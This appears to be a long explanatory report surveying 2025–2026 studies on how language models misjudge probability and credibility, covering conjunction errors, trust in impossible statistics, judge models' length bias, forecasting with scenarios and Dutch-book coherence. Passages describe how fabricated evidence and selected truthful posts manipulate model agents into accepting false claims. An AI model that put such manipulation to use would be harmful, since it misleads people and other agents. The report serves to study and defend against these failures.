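| GPT-4 Turbo | 357 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 241 | 17 |
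| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 160 | 4 |

The difference between the two columns is strong evidence that fitting details misled these models. Random inconsistency would produce similar numbers in both columns, and recalling the Linda problem would not explain the difference because both versions of each problem have the same structure. After only three worked examples, GPT-4o answered almost every problem correctly with either kind of detail.

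The experiment does not show why fitting details misled the models. The models may have judged each detail by how well it fit the description, or they may have averaged the probabilities of the two parts. Averaging would produce the same errors, because a detail that fits a description is usually also more probable than an unrelated one. The violinist problem could distinguish these explanations. Owning an umbrella is more probable than giving music lessons, so averaging could not explain why a model preferred "expert mountaineer and gives music lessons" to "expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella".

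Few tests of 2026 models vary only the detail. The closest is a follow-up in which Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev 30 new conjunction problems, 500 times each. The problems differed in subject, wording, grammar, language and how plausible the added event was. Jev chose the conjunction in 54% of its answers. It was always wrong on nine problems and always right on eleven, so its errors depended mostly on which problem it was given.

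The order of the options explains some of the errors. Jev was wrong 60% of the time when the conjunction came first and 48% when it came second. On two problems, reversing the order changed its answers from always wrong to always right.

Plausible details could have caused some of the remaining errors, but the problems differed in too many other ways to tell. Jev also answers without writing out any reasoning, so its error rate may not apply to models that reason before they answer. A clearer test would give both kinds of model the same description and shorter claim, present the options in both orders, and change only whether the added detail fits the description.

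## Whether language models treat detail as a sign of credibility

A language model that summarises a discussion or grades an answer has to judge how credible the text is. Detail can be a fair reason to believe a claim, since an analyst who reports a sample size and a margin of error has probably done more work than one who gives only a figure. But a model that gives weight to details without checking them can be misled by made-up numbers.

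### One analyst against three other sources

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this with simulated workplace chats. In each chat, a senior colleague, an outside institution, a third party such as a customer, and an analyst gave figures for the same quantity, and the model had to give its own best estimate. The quantity was a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign, or the share of a county's residents who had a disease.

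The researchers varied how the analyst presented the figure:

| What the analyst gave | Example from the retention chats |
|---|---|
| Figure only | "Around 75%" |
| Suitable method | 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% |
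| Unsuitable method | Technical terms from a procedure that doesn't fit the task |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same, with a measure of how well the model fits |

A sample of 2,400 accounts is too small to produce the narrow interval of 74.97–75.03%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should run from roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. The narrow interval would require about 8 million accounts.

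Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index:

Index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

Suppose the analyst says 75% and the others say 45%, 48% and 45%, which average 46%. A model that answers 66% scores (66 − 46) ÷ (75 − 46) = 0.69. A score of 0 means the model gave the analyst's figure no weight, and 1 means it adopted that figure. The plain average of all four sources would score 0.25.

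The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. When no other source sided with the analyst, their average index was about 0.11 for the figure alone, 0.56 for a suitable method with valid statistics, and 0.51 for the same method with impossible statistics. Pradhan and Goley calculate that adding impossible statistics to the method increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. This implies an index of about 0.39 for the method without statistics.

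More than half of the analyst's added influence therefore came from the description of the method, which was sound and deserved some weight. The mistake was to give the analyst more weight for impossible statistics than for no statistics. If anything, the impossible statistics should have counted against the analyst, because an impossible interval suggests an error or fabrication.

Some kinds of detail had little effect. The analyst had hardly more influence when describing an unsuitable method, even with statistics, than when giving the figure alone, so technical vocabulary was not enough.

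A precise number might also pull an estimate towards it without making the source seem credible. To check this, the researchers asked models which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. Models chose the analyst 76–100% of the time when the analyst gave impossible statistics, compared with 7–36% when the analyst gave only a figure. When the analyst gave an unsuitable method and statistics, five models chose the analyst 26–37% of the time, while OLMo did so 78% of the time.

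### Flaws that models can find but often don't use

Pradhan and Goley also showed each model the analyst's message by itself and asked for a statistical review. How often the models identified the exact flaw depended on the subject. In the advertising chats, the analyst compared 14 regions split into two groups of seven. There are 3,432 ways to make that split, so the test cannot give a p-value below 1 in 3,432, or 0.00029, but the analyst reported 0.00003. In the disease chats, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between two measures too unreliable to correlate above about 0.75.

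The table compares these detection rates with the analyst's share of influence in the chats. A source's influence is how far the average estimate moves when that source switches between a high and a low figure, and equal influence would give each source 25%. The shares are averages over the six models:

| Subject | Flaw identified in isolation | Share with method only | Share with valid statistics | Share with impossible statistics |
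|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 95–100% | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Advertising | 0–23% | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Disease | 20–97% | 65% | 74% | 79% |

In the retention chats, where the flaw was easiest to see, impossible statistics gained only about 30% as much extra influence as valid ones. In the advertising chats they gained slightly more than valid ones, but most models didn't recognize that the p-value was impossible, and a smaller p-value normally means stronger evidence. The disease chats are the clearest case of models failing to act on a flaw they could detect. Five of the six models identified the flaw at least 75% of the time in isolation, but the impossible correlation still gained more influence than the valid one.

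Models often endorsed the analyst's answer even when they questioned the interval. The five models with visible reasoning questioned the impossible interval in 12–29% of the retention chats, and they endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of those cases. In one chat, the analyst said 49% and the others averaged about 82%. Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" but settled on 52–55%. An answer of 54% has an index of 0.85.

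The comparison with isolated claims has a weakness, because the instructions changed as well as the setting. In the isolated test, the models were told they were statistical reviewers, and all six criticised every valid claim too. They may have missed flaws in the chats partly because nobody had asked them to look for them.

Measurements of internal activity in Qwen and OLMo suggest that the setting does matter. Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers on this activity for one subject and tested them on another, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With isolated claims, the classifiers separated valid from impossible statistics, averaging 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo. In the chats, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. Classifiers that separated suitable from unsuitable methods still scored 0.83 and 0.92 in the chats. So before the models began to reason, their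 internal activity reflected the kind of method but showed little sign of whether the numbers were possible.

### Warnings in the prompt

Telling the models to evaluate all sources critically made almost no difference. Telling them to check that each source's statistics were consistent lowered the analyst's influence in most models, usually by similar amounts for valid and impossible statistics. The third warning was a checklist that named the kinds of flaw in the experiment, such as too much precision for the sample size. It changed the index as follows:

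| Model | Impossible statistics, without and with checklist | Valid statistics, without and with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

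Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings produce blanket scepticism, because the models that gave less weight to impossible statistics also gave less to valid ones. This slightly understates the benefit of the checklist, which helped Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 tell good evidence from bad, although they also gave good evidence less weight. The gap between the weight given to valid and impossible statistics widened from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus, from 0.08 to 0.23 for Sonnet and from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4. But a real user would seldom know in advance which flaws to list.

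### Model judges and longer answers

Developers often use language models as judges to choose the better of two answers, and they train new models on such choices. If judges reward detail for its own sake, the new models will learn to supply it.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and four models judge the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the slightly longer one won 57%. But nobody rated the summaries' quality, and a longer summary may be better because it includes more of the article.

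Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, controlled for quality by expanding answers to about 2.8 times their length in ways that should have left the two versions tied. The score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter:

| Judge | Preference for the longer version |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
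| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

When Soumik had cut the shorter answer off, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. They could recognise missing content, but three of them also preferred padded answers. Four of the five preferred answers with headings and bullet points even more strongly over the same content in plain prose.

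Length can also be a useful cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work on reward models, which score answers during training. In that work, two methods of weakening the models' preference for length also made them less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on questions where people preferred the longer answer. Reward models can even prefer shorter answers. In a test on school maths problems in *One Bias After Another* (2026), four of five models picked the correct answer more often when it was concise than when it was verbose.

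### Specific details in a worse answer

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested length, citations and specific details separately. They started with pairs of answers that people had already ranked, added one of these features to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. A strong model then checked that the better answer was still better. The table gives the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong:

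| Judge | Length | Citations | Specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 28.2% | 45.5% |
| Auto-J 13B, trained as a judge | 73.8% | 42.4% | 75.1% |

Specific details rarely misled the first four judges, while length misled them more often. Some of the changed verdicts may be random, since across all the study's tests 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong but 291 wrong ones became correct. The check by a strong model may also have made the strong judges look better, because it removed pairs that such a model would get wrong.

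Models that judge answers about images do much worse. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the name of a park. One answer correctly says that the picture doesn't show the name, and the other gives a name and claims it appears on a bench. The model chose the second answer as the better one, although it answered correctly when asked the question directly.

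GPT-4o chose the same answer as people 85% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26% of the time when they preferred the less informative one, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Length explains part of this 59-point gap, which shrank to 45 points when the answers were of similar length.

Zou and colleagues reduced the problem by having the judge first correct both answers against the image and merge them into a reference answer. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 26% to 45% in the difficult cases, and from 85% to 90% in the others. Unlike a general warning, this method makes the judge check the details before comparing the answers.

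### Fabricated evidence and false claims

The judges in these experiments could have found the flaws from the material they were given, but a model that reads a news report or a medical note often cannot find flaws from the text alone. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their belief in false claims from 1 to 5, with and without fabricated supporting evidence. The evidence raised the scores by an average of 93%. For the subtlest false claims, GPT-5's average rose from 1.94 to 3.91.

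The models did not accept all supporting text. With cruder fabricated evidence, GPT-5's average score for those claims was 1.72, slightly lower than with no evidence. Human experts judged 89.5% of the more polished evidence credible, so a reader who couldn't check it might reasonably have believed it too. The result shows that fabricated evidence can mislead models, but not that they reasoned badly from that evidence.

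*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) likewise reports that less plausible false claims are harder to spread among model agents, though the agents still accepted a substantial share of them, even in mathematics.

The style of a false claim also affects whether models accept it. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes a study in which Mount Sinai researchers gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, concluded that a claim's wording affects the models' responses more than its correctness does, and warned that models can repeat a false recommendation from a hospital discharge note as if it were standard care. But according to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, most of the fallacious arguments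 the researchers added made models less likely to accept a claim, while appeals to authority made them more likely to.

True statements can also lead models to accept a claim that is more specific than the evidence supports. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours about six news events. In one case, posts reported that a police officer was present when an attack began and that he later died. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths.

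Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Some rumours were close to what the posts stated, so not every acceptance was a clear mistake. Acceptance stayed above 50% even with a majority vote among five runs of a model, as expected if the runs filled the same gap in the same way. A monitor that checked whether any single post directly supported the claim improved decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points.

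### The human error or a different one

People also take precise figures as a sign of knowledge, and irrelevant neuroscience or a meaningless equation can impress them. Pradhan and Goley suggest that people, unlike models, stop trusting precision once they recognise it as impossible. But they tested no people, so their experiment cannot show this. Most models in the experiment gave almost no extra weight to technical language that didn't fit the task, which hints that irrelevant technical language sways people more than models.

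OLMo's training history suggests that models did not learn to favour impressive statistics mainly from people's ratings of their answers. After its first stage of training on example answers, before any training on preferences, OLMo's index was only 0.02 higher for valid than for impossible statistics, and after the last stage it was 0.06 higher. The habit could come from human writing, in which published statistics are usually consistent and readers seldom need to check them.

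Models could produce some of the same results if they were generally inclined to believe statements, detailed or not. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites work by Markowitz and Hancock which found that models are more inclined than people to take statements as true. But this tendency cannot explain all the results, because the models in the chats gave little weight to an analyst who offered only a figure.

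The most direct test would give people and models the same chats, and the same claims to review in isolation. People who can spot the impossible interval in isolation make the same error as the models if they still give it extra weight in a chat, but not if they discount the analyst. The test should use flaws that both groups can find, because results from people who never spot the flaw would reveal little.

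Another test would separate trust in a source from the conjunction fallacy. A model could read the analyst's report, then estimate the probability that retention is above 70% and the probability that it is between 74.97% and 75.03%. The model would commit the fallacy if it gave the narrow range a higher probability, because every value in that range is also above 70%. If the report's statistics raised both estimates but the estimate for the narrow range remained lower, the model would have given the source too much credit without committing the fallacy.

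## How the scenarios that models write affect their estimates

Language models also produce details of their own. Before giving a forecast, a model usually writes out some reasoning, often with a scenario or two. That text becomes part of the model's input for what it writes next, so a detail it made up early on can influence the probability it gives at the end.

### Likely steps and unlikely stories

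A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. By the chain rule, the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, therefore has a 12% chance of being generated in exactly those words.

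Most of that uncertainty is about wording, which rarely matters. But the same arithmetic applies to the events in a story, so a chain of likely events can be unlikely as a whole. A model can write the story without multiplying the probabilities, and the last event can sound as certain as the first.

Choosing the most likely next step every time may not produce the most likely story. Suppose two countries have a 60% chance of signing a trade deal. If they sign, several things could follow, and the most likely of them has a 40% chance. If they don't sign, new tariffs are 90% likely. A writer who always chooses the most likely step will describe the deal and what is most likely to follow it. That story has a 24% chance of happening, while the story in which the talks fail and tariffs follow has a 36% chance.

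Writing one word at a time does not by itself cause false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that people also produce one word at a time, and that any set of probabilities for whole texts implies a probability for each next word. A model that had learned how often whole scenarios come true could express that knowledge word by word. But models learn mainly from what people write, and people don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen.

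### The probability of a sentence and the probability of an event

Suppose a model writes one sentence about a company's coming year, with these probabilities:

| Sentence | Probability that the model writes it |
|---|---|
| "The company will go bankrupt." | 2% |
| "The company will file for bankruptcy." | 1% |
| "A fraud scandal will bankrupt the company." | 4% |
| Any sentence in which the company survives | 93% |

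The model is twice as likely to write the sentence about fraud as the first sentence, although bankruptcy through fraud is the narrower event. This doesn't break the conjunction rule, because the figures are probabilities of specific wordings. The probability that the model describes an event is the sum of the probabilities of all the sentences that describe it. The model describes a bankruptcy 7% of the time and a bankruptcy caused by fraud 4% of the time. Totals like these always follow the conjunction rule, because every text about a bankruptcy through fraud is also a text about a bankruptcy.

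Estimates based on the scenarios a model writes can be inaccurate. Journalists write about plane crashes far more often than about safe landings, and a model trained on their articles may also write about crashes more often. If a company's real chance of bankruptcy is 1% and the model's scenarios lead it to estimate 7%, the estimate reflects how often such stories appear in writing.

The percentage a model gives when asked for one is a third quantity. A model can put the chance of bankruptcy at 3% and still describe a bankruptcy in 7% of its stories, because it doesn't get its answer by counting the stories.

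### How much accuracy a precise answer costs

A precise answer can't be right more often than a coarser answer that it implies. For example, if Einstein was born on 14 March 1879, he was born in 1879. Researchers can measure how much the extra detail lowers accuracy, and whether models leave it out when they are unsure.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, asked four fairly small models when and where prominent people were born and died. They then tried three ways of making the answers less precise. They told the models to give a coarser answer when uncertain about the details, they cut the original answers down to a fixed level of detail, and they trained the models to choose the level themselves. The accuracy for dates was:

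| Model | Original answers | Told to be coarser when unsure | Cut to the year | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 13.8% | 13.8% | 87.1% (cut to the century) | 56.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 39.3% | 74.5% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 62.3% | 84.0% | 70.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 56.9% | 83.3% | 62.6% |

In more than a third of its answers, Ministral gave an acceptable year but added a more precise date that made the answer count as wrong. Some of these may not have been real mistakes, because an answer also counted as wrong if it was more precise than the reference, which gives only a year or a century for some ancient figures.

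Telling the models to give a coarser answer when unsure helped Gemma but made little difference to the others. For places, it lowered Ministral's accuracy from 44% to 37%. These models rarely switched to a coarser answer when told to.

Training worked better. Ellinger and Groh asked each model the same question 20 times and found the most precise answer consistent with at least 16 of the responses. If the responses gave different days in 1879, for example, that answer was 1879. They then trained the model to give that answer straight away. On other kinds of question, all four trained models were more likely to give a less precise answer than before where the original model had been less confident. But the training also made Gemma attempt questions it had previously declined to answer, and it often got them wrong.

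Scoring on accuracy alone would reward a model for being as vague as possible. Ellinger and Groh therefore used a second score, which gives a correct answer up to 1 point depending on how informative it is, subtracts 1 point for an error and gives 0 for no answer. When LFM's dates were cut to the century, 87% were right, but they scored only 0.03 on average, barely better than giving no answer. Vagueness also complicates comparisons between models. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters was more accurate than GPT-4o on a hard set of factual questions when it could replace uncertain answers with vaguer ones, though this doesn't mean it had more factual knowledge.

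Larger models make unsupported claims less often, and excess precision explains only some of the unsupported claims. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write long answers to 2,280 factual prompts and split the answers into 11,705 claims. The evidence supported 92.3% of the claims and did not support the other 900 or so. For each claim, the researchers' system also wrote a coarser version, for example by removing an unsupported year. Their results imply that the evidence supported the coarser version of about 250 of the 900. The coarser versions of the other 650 or so were still unsupported, although even vaguer ones might have been supported.

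In practice, a system has to estimate which claims the evidence supports. The researchers' method made some claims less specific and deleted others, which raised the share of supported claims to 98.7%. Deleting doubtful claims without rewriting any did about as well, at 98.8%. But the researchers' method kept more of the answers' content, leaving 11,085 claims instead of 10,823.

### Why tests reward precise guesses

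Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so a model that knew only the season could have answered correctly with "autumn".

Most tests of language models award one point for the expected answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". When a question asks for a date, "in autumn" would earn nothing, while a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Training models to do well on such tests therefore encourages them to name a date. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

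"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeds a stated threshold, and setting the penalty for errors to match. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, and declining to answer earns 0. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure can then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it does better to decline. One that is 95% sure can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it does better to answer. This scoring rewards models for admitting ignorance, but it encourages coarser answers, such as "in autumn", only if the grader accepts them as correct.

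The argument proves that guessing is the best strategy on these tests, but it doesn't show how much of models' guessing the tests cause. Part of the problem begins in the first stage of training, before developers start optimising a model for tests. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so it has to have seen a birthday to know it. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage.

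### Imagining scenarios before forecasting

People who imagine an event tend to judge it more likely. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, included similar exercises in a comparison of 38 prompts. They gave 100 questions about events in late 2024 to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The basic prompt asked only for a probability, and the others added an instruction:

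| Added instruction | Average forecast | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | – |
| Imagine scenarios in which the event does and does not occur | 44.4% | −0.007 |
| Imagine that it has happened, then that it hasn't, and explain each outcome | 46.9% | −0.008 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | 42.8% | −0.011 |
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases it would happen | 42.7% | −0.014 |

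Lower Brier scores are better, so all four instructions seemed to help slightly, but none of the improvements was statistically significant in the main analysis. Moving every 45% forecast less than one percentage point in the right direction would improve the score by about 0.007. In a second study, which also included OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, the researchers combined the two scenario exercises. The score was 0.004 worse than with the basic prompt, but this difference was not significant either.

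Scenarios therefore did little harm or good in these experiments. But both exercises made the models consider the event happening and not happening, which is close to the standard remedy for this bias in people. The experiments don't show what happens when a model imagines only one outcome, like the students who imagined Carter winning the 1976 election.

One prompt in the second study did make forecasts significantly worse, by 0.023. With this prompt, the models had to invent two or three related statements, assume each was true in turn, and estimate the odds of the event again. Their forecasts averaged 50%, compared with 38% for a prompt that combined the two instructions about frequency. Assuming that helpful conditions hold could inflate a forecast, but the models also had to give odds at some points and a percentage at the end, which may have confused them.

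### Forecasting inside a story

A model can also write a story instead of an analysis. Earlier researchers had reported that when they asked GPT-4 for a scene in which a family watches the 2022 Academy Awards, it was good at naming the winners, although the ceremony took place after its training data ended. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested whether this works more generally by giving 12 models 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with summaries of relevant news.

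One prompt asked for a forecast directly. The other asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event. The prompt insisted that the two never get things wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes had them sigh over a failed prediction. Lu repeated the test with 130 later questions. The Brier scores for five of the models were:

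| Model | Direct, 334 questions | Script, 334 questions | Direct, 130 questions | Script, 130 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |

The script made 11 of the 12 models less accurate on the first set of questions and 10 of them less accurate on the second. DeepSeek-v3 would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The size of the loss in accuracy is less certain, since o3's loss was 0.063 on the first set but only 0.017 on the second.

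With the script, two Claude models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time, so it did not simply make events seem more likely. The comparison also cannot establish that the story's details caused the errors, because the direct prompt told models to consider what could move the forecast up or down and to give a range before settling on a figure. The models may have been less accurate with the script because it left less room for analysis. A fairer test would ask for the same analysis in both versions and add a story to only one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

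### Judging an event by its most extreme version

A scenario can also make a model's estimate too low. FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* (2026) describes this error in forecasting agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, which search the web and read pages before answering. An agent making this error imagines the most extreme version of an event, correctly judges it unlikely, and assigns that low probability to the event in general.

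In one case, the agent gave a 15% chance that the United States would carry out at least one confirmed drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela between 15 October and 31 December 2025. It cited Venezuela's Russian-supplied air defences, opposition in Congress and in the region, and analysts who thought there were too few American troops for a full-scale invasion. These were good reasons to doubt a major attack, but a single small strike was enough for the answer to be yes. One happened on 24 December, when the CIA hit an empty dock with a drone and killed nobody.

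Suppose there is a 4% chance of a major campaign, an 8% chance of only a limited open strike, and an 8% chance of only a covert drone strike. The chance of at least one strike is then 20%, but an agent that considered only the major campaign would answer 4%. A coherence check would miss this mistake, because the conjunction rule allows a broad event to be exactly as probable as one version of it.

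As in the conjunction fallacy, a more specific event influences the judgment of a broader one, but here it lowers the estimate. People similarly give a category a lower probability when the question names atypical examples.

The Venezuelan strike is weak evidence that 15% was wrong, because events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven. The forecast's Brier score was 0.72, and a forecast of 20% would have scored 0.64. Without a strike, 15% would have scored better than 20%, at 0.02 compared with 0.04. The agent had also considered a covert CIA operation but assumed it wouldn't involve a drone strike or airstrike.

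Another case is more persuasive because the error is visible in how the agent read the question. The agent gave a 7% chance that international inspectors would visit an Iranian nuclear facility other than Bushehr in the last three months of 2025, mainly because Iran was ending its cooperation with them. The main dispute was about access to the enrichment sites bombed in June, but a visit to any of about 13 undamaged facilities would have counted. Inspectors had been visiting some of these since late August, although Iran did not confirm it until November, after the forecast.

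In a third case, the agent gave a 3% chance that direct talks between Israel and Lebanon would be announced, taking "direct talks" to mean formal peace talks. The answer was yes because civilian representatives of both governments attended a meeting chaired by the United States. People could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as direct talks, so the error may be due more to the wording of the question than to the agent.

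### How common the error is

The cases come from a larger study, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026). Its agents answered 1,417 questions about late 2025 using only web pages saved before the outcomes were known. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts and found significant reasoning errors in 24.

Judging an event by its most extreme version is one of five kinds of error that the paper describes but does not count separately, so the reviewers found it in at most 24 of the 130 forecasts, and probably fewer. That is under 2% of all 1,417 questions, but the true rate could be higher or lower. The researchers kept only errors that the agent repeated in a second run. They also chose forecasts that had scored badly, and an estimate that is too low scores well whenever the event doesn't happen. If an agent gives 4%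 to events that have a 20% chance, four in five of these mistakes will look like good forecasts.

To limit hindsight bias, the researchers chose some of the 130 cases because the agent had done much worse on them than a more accurate forecasting system, which had given its reasons without knowing the outcomes. This is a better test than asking whether a surprising event should have been foreseen. However, the researchers built that system using the same questions and acknowledge that it may be too closely fitted to them.

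In one case described by Liptay and colleagues, a dramatic scenario seems to have raised the agent's estimate. A Nigerian university union had issued an ultimatum, begun a two-week warning strike and threatened an indefinite one. The Opus agent gave a 72% chance to a new national strike of at least a week by the end of 2025, while the more accurate system gave 30%. No such strike took place. The agent had read that the union would meet again before deciding, but left this out of its final reasoning. Liptay and colleagues conclude that it treated a bargaining threat as a commitment. The neat sequence from ultimatum to indefinite strike may also have made the forecast more convincing, but one case isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

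The more accurate system paid more attention to how its forecasts might fail. This was among the three most prominent features of its explanations 38% of the time, compared with 10% for the Opus agent. But its explanations followed a set structure, which may account for much of the gap. The similar exercise that Schoenegger and colleagues tested also did not significantly affect accuracy.

FutureSearch advises users to spell out the range of outcomes they have in mind. For Venezuela, that would mean naming a covert drone strike as well as an invasion. Users should still ask for one probability covering the whole range, because people who estimate each possibility separately often give probabilities whose total is too high. A model that does the same could overestimate the probability instead of underestimating it.

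## Whether AI forecasts of related events fit together

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as expert humans on ForecastBench, a running test made up of questions about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, the company behind the Superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving.

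A tournament with live human opponents avoids that problem. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

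Most such comparisons use yes/no questions, which can hide errors. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to forecast ranges for quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly turn, such as cases in an epidemic. More capable models gave worse ranges at long horizons because their high-end estimates followed the growth too far, a problem that yes/no scoring didn't reveal.

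These tests also score each forecast separately, so they don't show whether a system's forecasts are consistent with one another. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. But an agent can still break this rule when it answers related questions separately.

### Questions answered one at a time

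In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so at least one forecast is wrong.

Forecasting systems usually answer each question in a new session, without seeing their other answers. They may also find different articles each time and reason from different facts. In one session the system might focus on divisions within a candidate's party, and in another on the economy and the polls. Each forecast can look sensible by itself, and nothing in the procedure compares the two.

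Random noise in the forecasts can produce this error without any attraction to detail. Suppose the right probabilities are 40% for a win by at least 1% and 35% for a win by at least 5%, and each forecast has independent random noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The narrower event will then get the higher forecast about 24% of the time. This happens more often when the two probabilities are closer together.

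### Measuring incoherence with bets

A monotonicity check tests for this error, in which a narrower event gets a higher forecast than a broader one that contains it. A more general test treats each forecast as the price at which a trader can buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. In the election example, the trader buys a ticket on a win by at least 1% for $0.40 and sells one on a win by at least 5% for $0.50, keeping the $0.10 difference. If the candidate wins by 5% or more, the two $1 payouts cancel. If the candidate wins by at least 1% but less than 5%, the trader collects an extra $1. Otherwise neither ticket pays, so the trader makes at least $0.10 in every case.

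A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. The economist Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that, as a result, if no Dutch book exists, no other test of the same answers can find a breach of the rules of probability.

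Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence as the largest profit that a trader can guarantee per ticket traded. In symbols, the trader chooses the stakes bᵢ to make the worst-case value of this sum as large as possible:

Σ bᵢ × (outcomeᵢ − pᵢ), where Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

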